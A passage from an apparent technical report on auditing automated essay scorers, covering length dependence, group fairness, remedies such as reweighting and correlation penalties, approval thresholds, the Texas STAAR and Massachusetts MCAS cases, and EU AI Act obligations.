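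The influence figure is an angle, not a number of score points. It can suggest where a group difference comes from, but an auditor still has to compare the groups' scores to learn whether anyone gained or lost points.

### When an audit finds no gender bias

"No gender bias found" usually means that the auditor found no difference between how the machine and the human graders scored women and men. If the graders favoured one gender, a scorer that copied them perfectly would still pass this audit. The graders of the German and Swiss essays gave girls about 0.10 points more than boys of the same measured proficiency. This gap may have been fair, since the proficiency measure included no writing test, but an audit that used those grades as its standard could not detect any unfairness in them.

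Whether an audit finds a gap also depends on how small a gap it can detect. Yang and colleagues' results for GPT-4o may be consistent with Kwako and Ormerod's for XLNet, though they seem to conflict. A gender gap of 0.06 standard deviations, like XLNet's, would explain only about 0.3% of the variance in scoring errors. Given GPT-4o's agreement with the human graders, an audit of about 5,600 essays would miss a gap of that size roughly a quarter of the time.

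Auditors can also describe the same gap differently. XLNet's gender gap was statistically significant, so one auditor might report bias, while another might apply the usual limit of 0.10 and report none. A shift of 0.06 standard deviations would move about 24 students in every 1,000 across a pass mark set at the average. The people responsible for the test have to decide whether that matters.

An average over all women can hide opposite effects in smaller groups. A scorer might favour women on one question and men on another, or treat women differently depending on their first language. The two PERSUADE audits examined gender and language background separately, so they can't rule this out.

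Some unfairness is unrelated to any category that a test records. In the French exam, one candidate had typed "è" in place of "e" throughout an essay. A native speaker could read it easily, but the scorer graded it far too low. The researchers suggest that a keyboard problem or an undiagnosed eye condition may have been the cause. They found the essay by reading those that the scorer had got most wrong, and comparisons by gender or language would have missed it.

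## Changing a scorer that depends too much on length

Developers can make a trained scorer depend less on length by changing its features, the weights on those features, the responses it learns from or its training objective. Each of these changes tends to lower agreement with human grades, because length helps predict those grades. With zero-shot LLM scorers, some researchers have instead tried adding length to the score.

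### Dividing counts by length

The simplest remedy is to replace a count with a rate, such as errors per 100 words, as Attali and Burstein did for e-rater's error features. This requires a scorer with named features and takes almost no computation.

An error rate can still reward padding. An essay with 6 errors in 300 words has 2 errors per 100 words. If the student adds 100 words of memorised, error-free sentences, the rate falls to 1.5 and the essay looks more accurate. Rates are also unstable in short essays, where one error in 50 words counts the same as six in 300.

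Dividing also affects only the features the developer divides. E-rater's organization and development features still carried most of the information about length. A neural scorer may have no length feature to divide or reweight, as Gao and colleagues point out. Averaging a network's output over the words of an essay is a partial substitute. It lowered the QWK of Jeon and Strube's simple network by 0.03 on the ASAP essays but did not lower it on the TOEFL essays.

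### Limiting the weight on length

If a scorer has a word-count feature, the developer can cap its weight. Ben-Simon and Bennett (2007), in *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, tested this on an early form of e-rater's second version, whose 12 features included word count. ETS commonly fixed that feature's weight at 30% to keep it from dominating the score, and set the other weights by regression.

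The researchers asked two committees, each of five writing experts, to set the weights instead. Committee 1 saw the existing weights before making its final choice, and committee 2 did not. Each version then scored essays by 1,005 American eighth-graders. These are the results for the first of two essay questions:

| Who set the weights | Weight on length | Weight on organization and development | Correlation with human grade | Correlation with word count |
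|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, with length fixed | 30% | 14% | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Committee 1 | 19% | 24% | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Committee 2 | 2% | 29% | 0.59 | 0.73 |

Committee 1 cut the weight on length by a third, and the scores then correlated more strongly with length. It had moved weight to organization and development, which together carry much the same information as word count. Even with a weight of 2% on length, the scores correlated with word count at 0.73, compared with 0.57 for human grades. The second question produced the same order.

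Committee 2's weights lowered agreement with the human graders, but the lower weight on length may not be the main reason. The committee also raised the weight on topical vocabulary from 6% to 40%. Attali and Burstein found that e-rater's measures of topical vocabulary were far less consistent than its other features across two essays by the same student.

More moderate changes can have little effect on agreement with human graders or on reliability. When Attali and Burstein replaced the regression weights for each test with one fixed set for all tests, agreement with human graders hardly changed. Scores from Attali's later version with equal weights were less correlated with length and no less reliable. A developer who caps one feature should recalculate the correlation between the final scores and length, because other features may keep it high.

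New weights can also change how groups of test-takers score relative to one another. Attali and Burstein mention an analysis in which Asian TOEFL candidates had higher organization scores than other candidates but lower scores for grammar, usage and mechanics. Shifting weight from organization to grammar would lower their scores relative to other candidates' scores. The developer should therefore repeat the group comparisons after any change in weights.

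### Balancing the training set

A developer can also keep the scorer's design and change its training data so that every grade has the same mix of short, medium and long responses. Length then doesn't predict the grade in the training data, so the scorer is less likely to rely on it. This works for neural networks as well as regressions, but it requires access to the training data and enough responses whose length is unusual for their grade.

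The earlier example with two features shows the likely effect of balancing the training data. Its quality feature correlated with the grade at 0.7, and the regression put a weight of 0.37 on length. Balancing would reduce that weight to zero. On ordinary essays, the scores' correlation with length would drop from 0.77 to 0.42, and their correlation with the human grades from 0.78 to 0.70. The human grades correlated with length at 0.6, so the scores would become less correlated with length than the human grades are.

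Balancing doesn't remove a preference for length that the graders had. If they added a point to long essays, a long essay is worse than a short one with the same grade. To reproduce both grades in the training data, the scorer has to learn to add something for length.

The essays needed for balancing can also be scarce. In the German and Swiss collection of 1,308 essays, long essays with a score of 2 and short ones with a score of 4 were so rare that taking equal numbers of short, medium and long essays would leave at most 45 essays with a score of 2 and 66 with a score of 4. By contrast, *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (2026) reports that essay lengths in ASAP 2.0 overlap substantially between grades, and that some low-graded essays are unexpectedly long.

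The developer could keep all the essays and count the rare ones several times. But a long essay with a low grade is more likely than most to have been graded too low by mistake, and counting the essay ten times also counts any mistake ten times.

*Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning* (2026) reports a similar shortage. The researchers used matched pairs of essays to train a scorer not to underrate learners of English. Stricter matching left fewer pairs and reduced the score gap slightly less, while looser matching paired essays of different quality. Doubling the strength of the correction hardly narrowed the gap further and lowered QWK.

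The clearest measured benefit of balancing comes from a different task, training a language model to cite the sentences that support its answers. In *SelfCite* (2025), the preferred training examples had slightly longer citations, and the model learned to cite too much. Inserting random citations to even out the lengths reduced the average citation length from 152.9 to 105.7 and raised precision from 62.9 to 82.3.

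The developer of an essay scorer could try something similar by adding padded copies of essays to the training data. Human graders would have to grade the copies, since padding may make an essay worse.

### Penalising dependence during training

Gao and colleagues changed the goal of training instead. Their method needs no length feature inside the network, only a length that a separate program can measure for each response. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

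loss = −ρ(scores, human grades) + λ × ρ(scores, length)

Here ρ is the Spearman correlation, and λ (lambda) is a weight the developer chooses. The first term rewards the network for ranking responses as the human graders did. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes it when its scores also rank responses by length. Ranks change in jumps, which ordinary training methods can't handle, so the researchers used a smooth approximation of them.

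They tried weights from 0 to 0.30 on the Speak & Improve recordings, penalising word count in the text scorer and speaking time in the audio scorer:

| | Text scorer | Audio scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Penalised feature | Word count | Speaking time |
| Its correlation with human grades | 0.659 | 0.450 |
| Its correlation with scores, no penalty | 0.874 | 0.705 |
| λ at which the scores matched the human level | about 0.13 | about 0.17 |

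Gao and colleagues describe the text scorer's accuracy at its matching point as still competitive and the audio scorer's loss of accuracy as moderate. The formula gives a rough upper limit on both losses. Training should accept lower accuracy only if the penalty shrinks by at least as much, so the loss can't exceed λ times the fall in the correlation with length. For the text scorer, the limit is 0.13 × (0.874 − 0.659), or about 0.03, so its correlation with human grades could fall from 0.761 to no lower than 0.73. For the audio scorer, the limit is about 0.04, so the correlation could fall from 0.612 to no lower than 0.57. These limits assume that training finds the best solution and that the correlations are similar on new recordings.

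Accuracy and the correlation with length both fell more steeply with larger weights. The researchers call this range "malpractice suppression" and suggest it for tests where candidates might talk longer to raise their scores.

Gao and colleagues also checked whether the penalty damaged the scorers in general, by looking at measures it did not target. The correlation between the scores and the speech recogniser's confidence in its transcript stayed nearly the same until the penalty's weight became large. The number of different words became less correlated with the text scorer's scores, as word count did, which they expected because the two counts are so closely related. Human graders seemed to respond more to the variety of a speaker's words than to their number, so the penalty may also take away credit for a wide vocabulary.

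A school that buys a finished scorer can't use this method, because it requires graded responses and the ability to retrain the network. A rank-based loss only puts the responses in order, so the developer has to add a step that places them on the 1–6 scale. The researchers found the two matching weights on their evaluation recordings, but a developer should choose λ on one set of responses and check the result on another.

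A scorer can match the human grades' correlation with word count and still treat length differently from the graders. If the text scorer's scores had a correlation of 0.659 with word count and about 0.75 with the human grades, their partial correlation with word count, holding the human grade fixed, would still be about 0.33. That is far below the original 0.76, but people who said more would still tend to score higher than others with the same human grade. Random error in the human grades explains some of this, and it also means that 0.659 is probably too low a target.

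The experiment didn't include altered responses either, so it doesn't show how many points a candidate would gain from the original or the changed scorer by repeating an answer. Scoring matched pairs of original and altered responses with both scorers would measure that gain.

### Adding length to a language model's score

Judged by agreement, the open-weight LLMs that Rangel and Davalos tested gave scores that were too weakly correlated with length. After calibration on 100 graded essays, length alone reached a QWK of 0.688, higher than any of these models, and the three best models combined with length reached 0.758.

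The combination is a regression followed by five dividing lines. In one of the 40 random splits of the essays, it was:

s = −6.91 + 0.57 × (average of the three models' scores) + 1.39 × ln(number of words)

The natural logarithm, ln, makes each doubling of length count the same. The cutoffs were 1.83, 2.52, 3.43, 4.08 and 5.03, and an essay's grade was 1 plus the number of cutoffs that s exceeded.

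Rangel and Davalos describe a 610-word essay with a human grade of 5 that all three models graded 3. With the rounded figures above, s = −6.91 + 1.71 + 8.91 = 3.71 (the published value is 3.68). This is above three of the cutoffs, so the essay gets a 4.

If the essay had 300 words and the models still graded it 3, s would be −6.91 + 1.71 + 7.93 = 2.73. That passes only two lines, so the essay would get a 3. The same equation gives the grade for other lengths:

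| Length of an essay that all three models graded 3 | Final grade |
|---|---|
| Under about 160 words | 1 |
| About 160 to 260 words | 2 |
| About 260 to 500 words | 3 |
| About 500 to 800 words | 4 |
| Over about 800 words | 5 |

Doubling an essay's length adds 0.96 to s, while raising all three models' scores by a full point adds only 0.57. A student who pasted a 300-word essay twice would move from a 3 to a 4, as long as the repetition did not lower the models' scores.

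The method needs few graded essays to reproduce human grades. It reached 0.716 with 25 graded essays and 0.771 with 400. It also corrected the tendency of the models' scores to cluster in the middle. Of the essays that humans graded 5 or 6, it gave 71% a 5 or 6, compared with 9% for the best model without calibration. Errors of two points or more fell from 7% of essays to 3%.

The equation is less reliable on a new essay question. When Rangel and Davalos fitted it to six questions and tested it on the seventh, the average QWK was 0.74. But on the question about car-free cities, the calibrated models alone had a QWK of 0.70, and adding length lowered it to 0.63. They therefore recommend fitting the length term separately for each question.

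They also advise against using length as a scoring feature for consequential decisions, because doing so partly reproduces the graders' reliance on length. But they suggest that schools could combine LLM scores with length if people review the essays with extreme predicted scores. That review would miss the pasted essay, which gets an ordinary 4. Setting the dividing lines without the length term is safer, though it recovers much less agreement.

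### Agreeing with graders or measuring the skill

Some of these remedies raise QWK and others lower it, so choosing the one with the highest QWK would nearly always favor reliance on length. Low reliance on length can count as a weakness or a strength, depending on the standard used. *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* describes its small models as under-using the length cue, while Kucia and colleagues warn that a scorer which relies too much on simple features is exploiting a spurious correlation instead of judging the writing.

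The argument for following the graders is that they read the essays, and any other target depends on someone's opinion of how they should have scored them. The objection is that nobody knows quite what graders are responding to. ETS has acknowledged that little published research examines how graders reach their judgments, which could undermine confidence in programs built to imitate them. Graders may partly be rewarding length itself, as the correlational study by Fleckenstein and colleagues suggested. Attali and Burstein add that a scorer using length alone is clearly not valid, even though it can agree with graders almost as well as they agree with one another.

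Students' results on other writing can help show whether a scorer rewards empty length. Ben-Simon and Bennett had results for 687 of their students on two other essays, which different people had graded. If the usual weights had been rewarding empty length, committee 2's weights might have predicted those results better. Instead, their correlations were 0.44 and 0.52 on the two questions, compared with 0.49 and 0.53 for the usual weights and 0.52 and 0.56 for human grades. But the other essays came from the same national writing test, and if its graders also rewarded length, the comparison favors scorers that do. Coursework written without time pressure would be a better standard.

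Experts can also read the essays on which the scores disagree. For each question, Ben-Simon and Bennett gave each committee 60 essays that its version of e-rater and a human grader had scored two to four points apart. The experts saw both scores without labels and chose one or gave their own. Committee 2's judgments correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 with the human grades, but at only 0.28 and 0.36 with the e-rater scores based on the committee's own weights. Some of the essays e-rater overrated merely restated the question. The experts' priorities were sensible, but e-rater's features didn't measure what the experts had in mind.

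The people responsible for the test should make the final decision, with advice from writing teachers and the institutions that use the scores. A developer who moves the weight on length from 30% to 2%, or λ from 0.13 to 0.30, changes what the test measures. Ben-Simon and Bennett call this kind of adjustment a "construct redefinition". They see an advantage in it because people can debate explicit weights more openly than graders' private habits. Gao and colleagues also leave the choice between matching human graders and suppressing malpractice to the assessment's designer.

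The way experts are asked can affect the weights they choose. Both committees began by giving length a low weight, 11% in committee 1 and 4 to 5% in committee 2. Both then learned how e-rater measured each quality, and committee 1 also saw the existing weights. Committee 1 ended at 19% and committee 2 at 2%. Within committee 1, individual weights for the first question ranged from 10 to 40%, and an average of such different opinions is a weak basis for a scoring rule.

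Experts could help the developer choose a remedy by comparing versions of the same essay. Before seeing any machine scores, they would read the essay with and without 100 words of repetition, and with and without a new reason, and say how much each addition should affect the grade. The developer can then look for the smallest change to the scorer that produces those differences. If the experts conclude that the original graders rewarded repetition, the developer needs to have at least part of the training set regraded under a rubric that gives no credit for it.

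## Approving a scorer and monitoring it in use

The people responsible for a test have to decide whether a scorer is good enough before it grades real test-takers. They usually check its agreement with human graders against limits that Williamson, Xi and Breyer published in 2012. None of those limits concerns length, so a scorer can meet them all and still reward padding.

### Evidence before use

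*Establishing Standards of Best Practice in Automated Scoring* (Wood, Yao and colleagues, 2021) draws ten standards from 16 sources. Under these standards, accuracy comes first, but developers should also explain which features the scorer uses and how human graders produced the training scores. The scores should be fair to different groups and relate to outside measures, such as course grades, much as human scores do. Wood and colleagues would question a score that depends mainly on word count, but they set no limit on how closely scores may correlate with word count.

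The evidence for a scorer also has to suit how its scores will be used. In the most cautious arrangement, test-takers receive a human score and the machine only checks it, with a second person brought in if the two scores differ too much. A less cautious one averages the human and machine scores. Wood and colleagues consider a machine score alone more suitable for practice tools and low-stakes tests.

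*Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* argues that LLM scorers need more documentation than feature-based ones because nobody can trace how an LLM reaches a score. Developers should record why they chose the model, how they wrote the prompt, and any graded examples or further training they gave it.

### The usual thresholds

These are the common limits that Wood and colleagues list. The first three come from Williamson, Xi and Breyer:

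| Check | Limit |
|---|---|
| QWK between machine and human scores | At least 0.70 |
| Loss of QWK compared with two human graders | No more than 0.10 |
| Overall SMD | Between −0.15 and +0.15 |
| Standard deviation of human scores ÷ that of machine scores | Between 0.67 and 1.50 |
| Loss of exact agreement compared with two human graders | No more than about 5 percentage points |

The figure of 0.70 comes from treating agreement as a correlation. Squaring it gives 0.49, which means the machine scores account for about half of the variance in the human scores. The second limit rules out a scorer whose agreement with human scores is 0.75 on a task where two human raters reach 0.90. The fourth rules out a scorer whose scores are bunched too closely together. The median open-weight LLM would fail it on the ASAP 2.0 essays because its scores had only 62% of the human spread, a human-to-machine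 ratio of 1.6.

All five checks compare machine scores with human ones, so a scorer can do well on them by relying on length. The length-only baseline for the ASAP 2.0 essays had a QWK of 0.688, compared with 0.745 between two human graders. It passes the second check and misses the first by only 0.012. The formula that combined three LLMs with length passes both, and its average should be close to the human average because its dividing lines came from human grades, but it could still give a student a higher score for pasting the same essay twice.

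A scorer can also meet the limits and still be inaccurate. The scorer had a QWK of 0.86 on the question where Casabianca and colleagues found almost identical averages but poor prediction of true scores.

### The Texas study

Since December 2023, a computer program has scored most written answers on STAAR, the annual tests for Texas schoolchildren. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* evaluates the program on 9.7 million answers to 24 reading and language arts questions, 16 with short answers and eight with essays. Its pages carry the address of Cambium Assessment, which built the program, so the report is not an independent audit.

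Two graders each give an essay 0 to 3 points for ideas and 0 to 2 for conventions, such as spelling and grammar. The reported score is the sum of their scores, so the maximum is 6 for ideas and 4 for conventions. The engine does the same with two models, one trained on the first grader's scores and one on the second's. Cambium trained the models on earlier answers, retrained them on answers from the spring 2024 test, and then rescored everything.

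People scored 28.2% of the answers without seeing the engine's score, and the human score was final. The engine sent them answers for three reasons:

- About 10% went at random, to check the engine and the graders.
- About 2% had unusual wording or scores.
- About 16% had low confidence, meaning that a statistical model put them in the tenth least likely to match a human score. The share exceeds 10% because either version of the engine could send an answer.

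The results on the random sample, with one row for the low-confidence answers, were:

| | Short answers | Essays: ideas | Essays: conventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| QWK with human scores | 0.74 to 0.96 | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.81 to 0.88 |
| Exact agreement | 72 to 98% | 49 to 59% | 54 to 61% |
| Largest SMD, ignoring direction | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| QWK on low-confidence answers | 0.44 to 0.89 | 0.51 to 0.76 | 0.38 to 0.67 |

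The last row suggests that the confidence measure works, since it picks out answers that the engine scores inaccurately. Human raters also agreed with each other less on those answers.

The agency concludes that every question met all its criteria on the random sample. But the engine had also been trained on about a quarter of the short answers in that sample and 12% of the essays. One grade 10 question failed on answers held back from training. The engine matched the human score on 77.0% of those answers, while two people matched each other on 84.1%. Even those answers may have been easier to score than usual, because the retraining data consisted mainly of answers on which two graders had agreed.

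The study compared results for girls, boys, Black, Latino and White students, students from low-income families, and emergent bilingual students, who are still learning English. The only failures were on the same grade 10 question, where exact agreement fell too far below the human level for boys and for emergent bilingual students. The agency used the overall SMD limit of 0.15 for groups instead of the stricter 0.10. With the stricter limit, a grade 3 short-answer question would have failed for all seven groups, because the engine scored them 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations higher than the human graders did. That is general leniency more than group bias. The study didn't compare students from different groups who had the same human score, so it can't rule out the conditional differences that Loukina and colleagues measured.

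None of the study's tables relates scores to length. The random sample contains more than 900,000 answers with both human and machine scores, so the agency could add the length checks with little extra work.

### Rescoring disputes in Texas

As of July 2026, the agency's *Technical Digest* page listed no later study devoted to automated scoring. Most of the newer evidence comes from school districts that asked people to rescore their students' tests. The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade* reports that Dallas submitted more than 5,000 tests for rescoring and about a third received higher scores. After rescoring in Arlington, 38 schools received higher ratings in December 2025, and some moved from an F to a D.

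Those results don't show that the engine is too harsh. In the spring 2024 sample, the engine and the human graders gave different scores for ideas on 41 to 51% of essays, so rescoring even a random set would raise many scores and lower many others. Districts presumably chose tests that looked too low, and a score of zero can only rise. A $50 fee, which San Antonio Report says the state waives if it finds an error, also gave them a reason to choose carefully.

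District leaders had also complained about the number of zeros on essays. Excluding the automatic zeros described below, the engine gave zeros for ideas less often than people did on all eight essay questions in the spring 2024 sample, for example 38% against 47% in grade 5. A Texas court ruled against the districts in July 2025. According to Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*, Chief Justice Scott Brister was not persuaded by the rescoring results and wrote that such questions "do not lend themselves to precise scores".

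A better test would give random samples of machine-scored and human-scored answers to new graders who don't know which is which. The agency would then publish how many scores fell as well as how many rose.

### A failure in Massachusetts

Massachusetts uses both people and software to score the English essays in its state tests, the MCAS. In 2025, about 1,400 of 750,000 essays received wrong scores, affecting 145 districts, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). The state blamed a temporary technical issue. A teacher in Lowell noticed the problem in mid-July while looking at preliminary results. One essay that deserved a 6 out of 7 had received a 0. According to a summary of the same report, Cognia, the state's contractor, rescored the affected essays and rechecked random batches, and the problem was over by early August.

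The usual statistics could easily have missed this because fewer than two essays in 1,000 were scored wrongly. Even if all 1,400 had lost six points, the state average would have fallen by only about 0.01 points, and a random check of 1,000 essays would have had about a 15% chance of including none of them.

More targeted checks would have been more likely to catch the fault. A program could send every zero on an essay of ordinary length to a person, since a student who wrote 400 words rarely deserves a zero. Staff could also run a fixed set of essays with known scores through the live system several times a day and stop scoring if any result changes. The second check might still miss a fault that affected only some essays, so the preliminary review by teachers is worth keeping.

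### Flags and human review

Flags pick out answers that the scorer may handle badly. The main ones in the Texas system are:

| Kind of answer | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Very short essay | Eight words or fewer | Automatic zero |
| Repetitive answer | Mostly the same text copied over and over | Automatic zero |
| Copied essay | At least 80% matches the reading passage, question or directions | Automatic zero |
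| Unfamiliar wording | Too many words that are absent from the training answers | Expert scores it |
| Unusual score | A very short essay scores above the minimum, or the two models differ by more than one point | Expert scores it |

About one essay in ten received an automatic zero, mostly for being too short or copied. In grade 3, it was nearly one in six. No person checks these zeros, and the agency leaves them out of its agreement figures, so the study can't show how often the rules are wrong. Having graders score a random sample of these essays would provide an estimate.

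When experts checked essays with unfamiliar wording, they gave 97 to 100% of them a zero for ideas, depending on the grade level. The agency is considering whether to stop sending these essays to people. If it had given them automatic zeros in 2024, around 50 of the 1,868 third-graders who wrote them would have lost points.

The list has no flag for very long answers, which matter most in an audit of length. The repetition flag may also miss a student who restates one point in new words, as some writers in the ETS challenge did. Off-topic answers are another gap. Human graders have a code for them, but the engine's model for predicting such codes had too few training examples on most questions.

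LLM scorers can also misjudge very short answers. No More Marking, which uses AI to compare pieces of school writing, says genuine AI errors typically occur in cases such as a very short response in place of an essay. It considers such anomalies hard to prevent but easy to find and correct afterwards, which works only if someone looks for them before the scores have consequences.

Flags catch only the problems someone expected, so humans should also grade a random sample of answers. The sample should include long and short answers in their natural proportions, and the auditor can add extra very long ones as a separate sample. Graders should not see the machine score, which might influence theirs.

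### Monitoring as test-takers adapt

A scorer can become less accurate without any change to its code, because students and teachers learn what raises its scores. An Austin teacher told the Chronicle that she had used AI to score a practice essay because "this is who's going to be your evaluator". Students who learn that long answers score well may start to pad theirs.

In Texas, staff review four reports every day of testing, covering how many answers go to human graders and how well the engine agrees with those graders. The agency told the Chronicle that if the engine doesn't match human graders closely enough, it pauses scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores the affected answers. David DeMatthews, a professor of educational leadership at the University of Texas, worries that people will stop doing such checks.

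Daily agreement figures won't reveal a slow shift toward padding, particularly if human graders reward some of it too. For each test date, an auditor should therefore compare:

- the average length of answers to the same or similar questions
- the points gained per 100 words in human and in machine scores
- the average error in the longest fifth of answers
- the score change when someone adds padding to a fresh set of answers

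If answers grow longer and machine scores rise while human scores stay flat, students have probably found a weakness in the scorer. Retraining it on new human scores may fix this, but only if the human graders give no credit for padding.

Retraining also produces a different scorer, so the length and group checks must be repeated each time. The same applies when a developer edits an LLM's prompt or the supplier replaces the model. A dated copy of the settings and a fixed set of test essays make such changes visible.

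### Professional standards and the EU AI Act

In the United States, the main professional code is the 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. Wood and colleagues quote its relevant rules. Under Standard 4.19, developers should document the theoretical and empirical basis for a scoring algorithm and the characteristics of responses at each score level. Standard 6.8 calls for documentation of the algorithm's accuracy, and Standard 3.8 calls for evidence that the scores are valid for relevant groups. Standard 4.20 covers the training and monitoring of human graders, including changes in their scoring over time. The code isn't a law, and the rules Wood and colleagues quote set no numerical limit for length.

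The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main duties for educational scorers do not apply yet. The Act classes certain uses in education as high-risk, and e-Assessment Association's *EU AI Act* lists systems that evaluate learning outcomes among the uses close to that category. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for these rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. From then on, providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, examine their training data, keep technical records, allow human oversight and test accuracy, but the Act sets no threshold for QWK or length dependence.

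Not every scorer will count as high-risk. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) describes an exception for systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they don't "materially influence the outcome" of a decision. A program that only checks human scores might qualify, but the case would be weak for one that gives most students their final score. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* notes that providers who rely on the exception must document their reasons. The European Commission published draft guidance on these boundaries in May 2026 and took comments until 23 July.

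Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments also extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which may help auditors who need records of ethnicity for group audits.

### What an audit report should contain

- **Scorer and auditor:** the version, training data, and features or prompt, and whether the auditor works for the developer.
- **Purpose:** what the test measures, how people will use the scores, and the written decision on how much length may count.
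- **Sample:** the dates, questions and method of selection, the answers left out and why, and confirmation that none of them helped to train the scorer.
- **Human scores:** how many people graded each answer, how they trained, and how well they agreed.
- **Agreement:** the checks in the table of thresholds, for each question, with confidence intervals.
- **Length:** the correlations of length with human and machine scores, the partial correlations, the length-only baseline, and the average error in each fifth of the answers by length.
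- **Altered answers:** the score change in points for each kind of padding, repetition or rewording, and the share that the system flagged.
- **Groups:** the number of people in each group and the score differences, corrected for grader error, with and without length held fixed.
- **Flags and human review:** each rule, how many answers it caught, how often a human check found it wrong, and whose score is final.
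- **Monitoring:** the checks after approval, how often staff run them, which results stop the scoring, and who can order a stop.
- **Errors and appeals:** known failures, and how many rescored answers went up, went down or stayed the same.
- **Decision:** the approved uses, any conditions, the person responsible, and the date or change that will trigger the next audit.
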